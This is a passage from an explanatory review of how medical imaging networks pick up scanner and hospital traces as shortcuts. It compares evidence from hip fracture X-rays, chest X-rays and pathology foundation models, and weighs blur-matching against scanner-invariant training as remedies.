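Masking removed the most information about race but left the difference between groups unchanged. Evening out the contrast left race as easy to predict as before, but the difference was slightly smaller. Sutariya and Petersen don't report how much these differences vary between training runs, so small changes may be due to chance. Still, the amount of information about race in a network's internal values was a poor guide to how evenly it diagnosed patients. The same caution applies to foundation models whose embeddings reveal the hospital.

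### Changing the scanner's traces

Badgeley and colleagues considered hiding the pixels that identify a scanner, but matched patients instead. Howard and colleagues changed which hospitals appeared in training. Both methods leave scanner traces in the images, so they can't separate a scanner's effect from the effects of everything associated with it. The table compares the evidence on the three claims.

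| Evidence | Can a network identify the source? | Does the source correlate with the label? | Does the answer change when only the source's traces change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Yes, the scanner | Yes | Not tested |
| Cancer Genome Atlas slides | Yes, the hospital | Yes, for many labels | Not tested |
| Foundation models, slides from different hospitals | Yes, the hospital | Partly, since some hospitals lacked some cancers | Not tested |
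| Foundation models, rescanned slides | Embeddings differ by scanner | Not needed for this test | Yes, the scores shift |
| Melanoma competition | Not tested | Not reported | Not tested |
| Race in chest X-rays | Not tested | Yes, for settings such as the view | Not tested for a diagnosis |

A model's scores may shift on rescanned slides because the new images are blurrier or otherwise unfamiliar, so even rescanning doesn't show that the model uses one scanner as a sign of disease. Jabbour and colleagues came closer to showing a shortcut because they added filters to the images and controlled how the filters were linked to heart failure.

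To test the hip fracture classifier, a researcher could take outpatient X-rays without a fracture and process them to match the emergency machine's sharpness, noise and compression. If the fracture scores rise, the classifier relies on something the processing changed. The processing can't have hidden a fracture, because there was none. A different change of similar strength would serve as a control, as with the planted blur in hand X-rays.

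### Why blurring everything to one resolution is an imperfect remedy

Applying the same blur to every image reduces differences in sharpness but does not remove them. Suppose one scanner's optics blur the picture with σ = 0.8 pixels and another's with σ = 1.6. Adding a blur of σ = 2 to both gives totals of 2.15 and 2.56, so the second scanner's images are still softer.

To make the two scanners' images equally sharp, the researcher has to blur only the sharper ones, here with σ = √(1.6² − 0.8²) = 1.39. This also smooths the noise in those images. The noise in the other scanner's images stays sharp, because it arises in the sensor after the optics have blurred the picture. A network could then tell the scanners apart by their noise. Differences in colour and contrast would also remain. Sutariya and Petersen cite a study that identified race using only the number of pixels at each grey level,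 not their positions.

Blurring may remove signs of disease before it removes traces of the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues could still identify the scanner perfectly after shrinking their X-rays to 299 pixels, and they name the loss of resolution as a limitation of their fracture detector. Wollek and colleagues' networks did worse on small nodules when trained on lower-resolution chest X-rays. For cervical cells, Sultana and colleagues describe the fine texture inside the nucleus as essential for grading abnormalities. A blur strong enough to hide the difference between two scanners could also hide this texture.

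Matching images properly also requires knowing how each was made. Of the 28 datasets Sultana and colleagues reviewed, 17 had no reported image file format and 16 had no reported scanning mode, which determines which layers of cells are in focus.

An alternative is to keep the detail and train the network to respond the same way to the same tissue from different scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* did this while training a classifier to predict a lung cancer mutation, and reports better results across scanners without losing accuracy. Hou and Huang instead left the foundation model unchanged and corrected its embeddings, using other regions of the same slide to estimate the scanner's effect. This reduced the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue by 16% to 39%. Both methods learn from slides scanned on more than one machine. Equivalent data is harder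 to collect for X-rays, because repeating a patient's X-ray on a second machine means a second dose of radiation, whereas a laboratory can simply rescan a glass slide.
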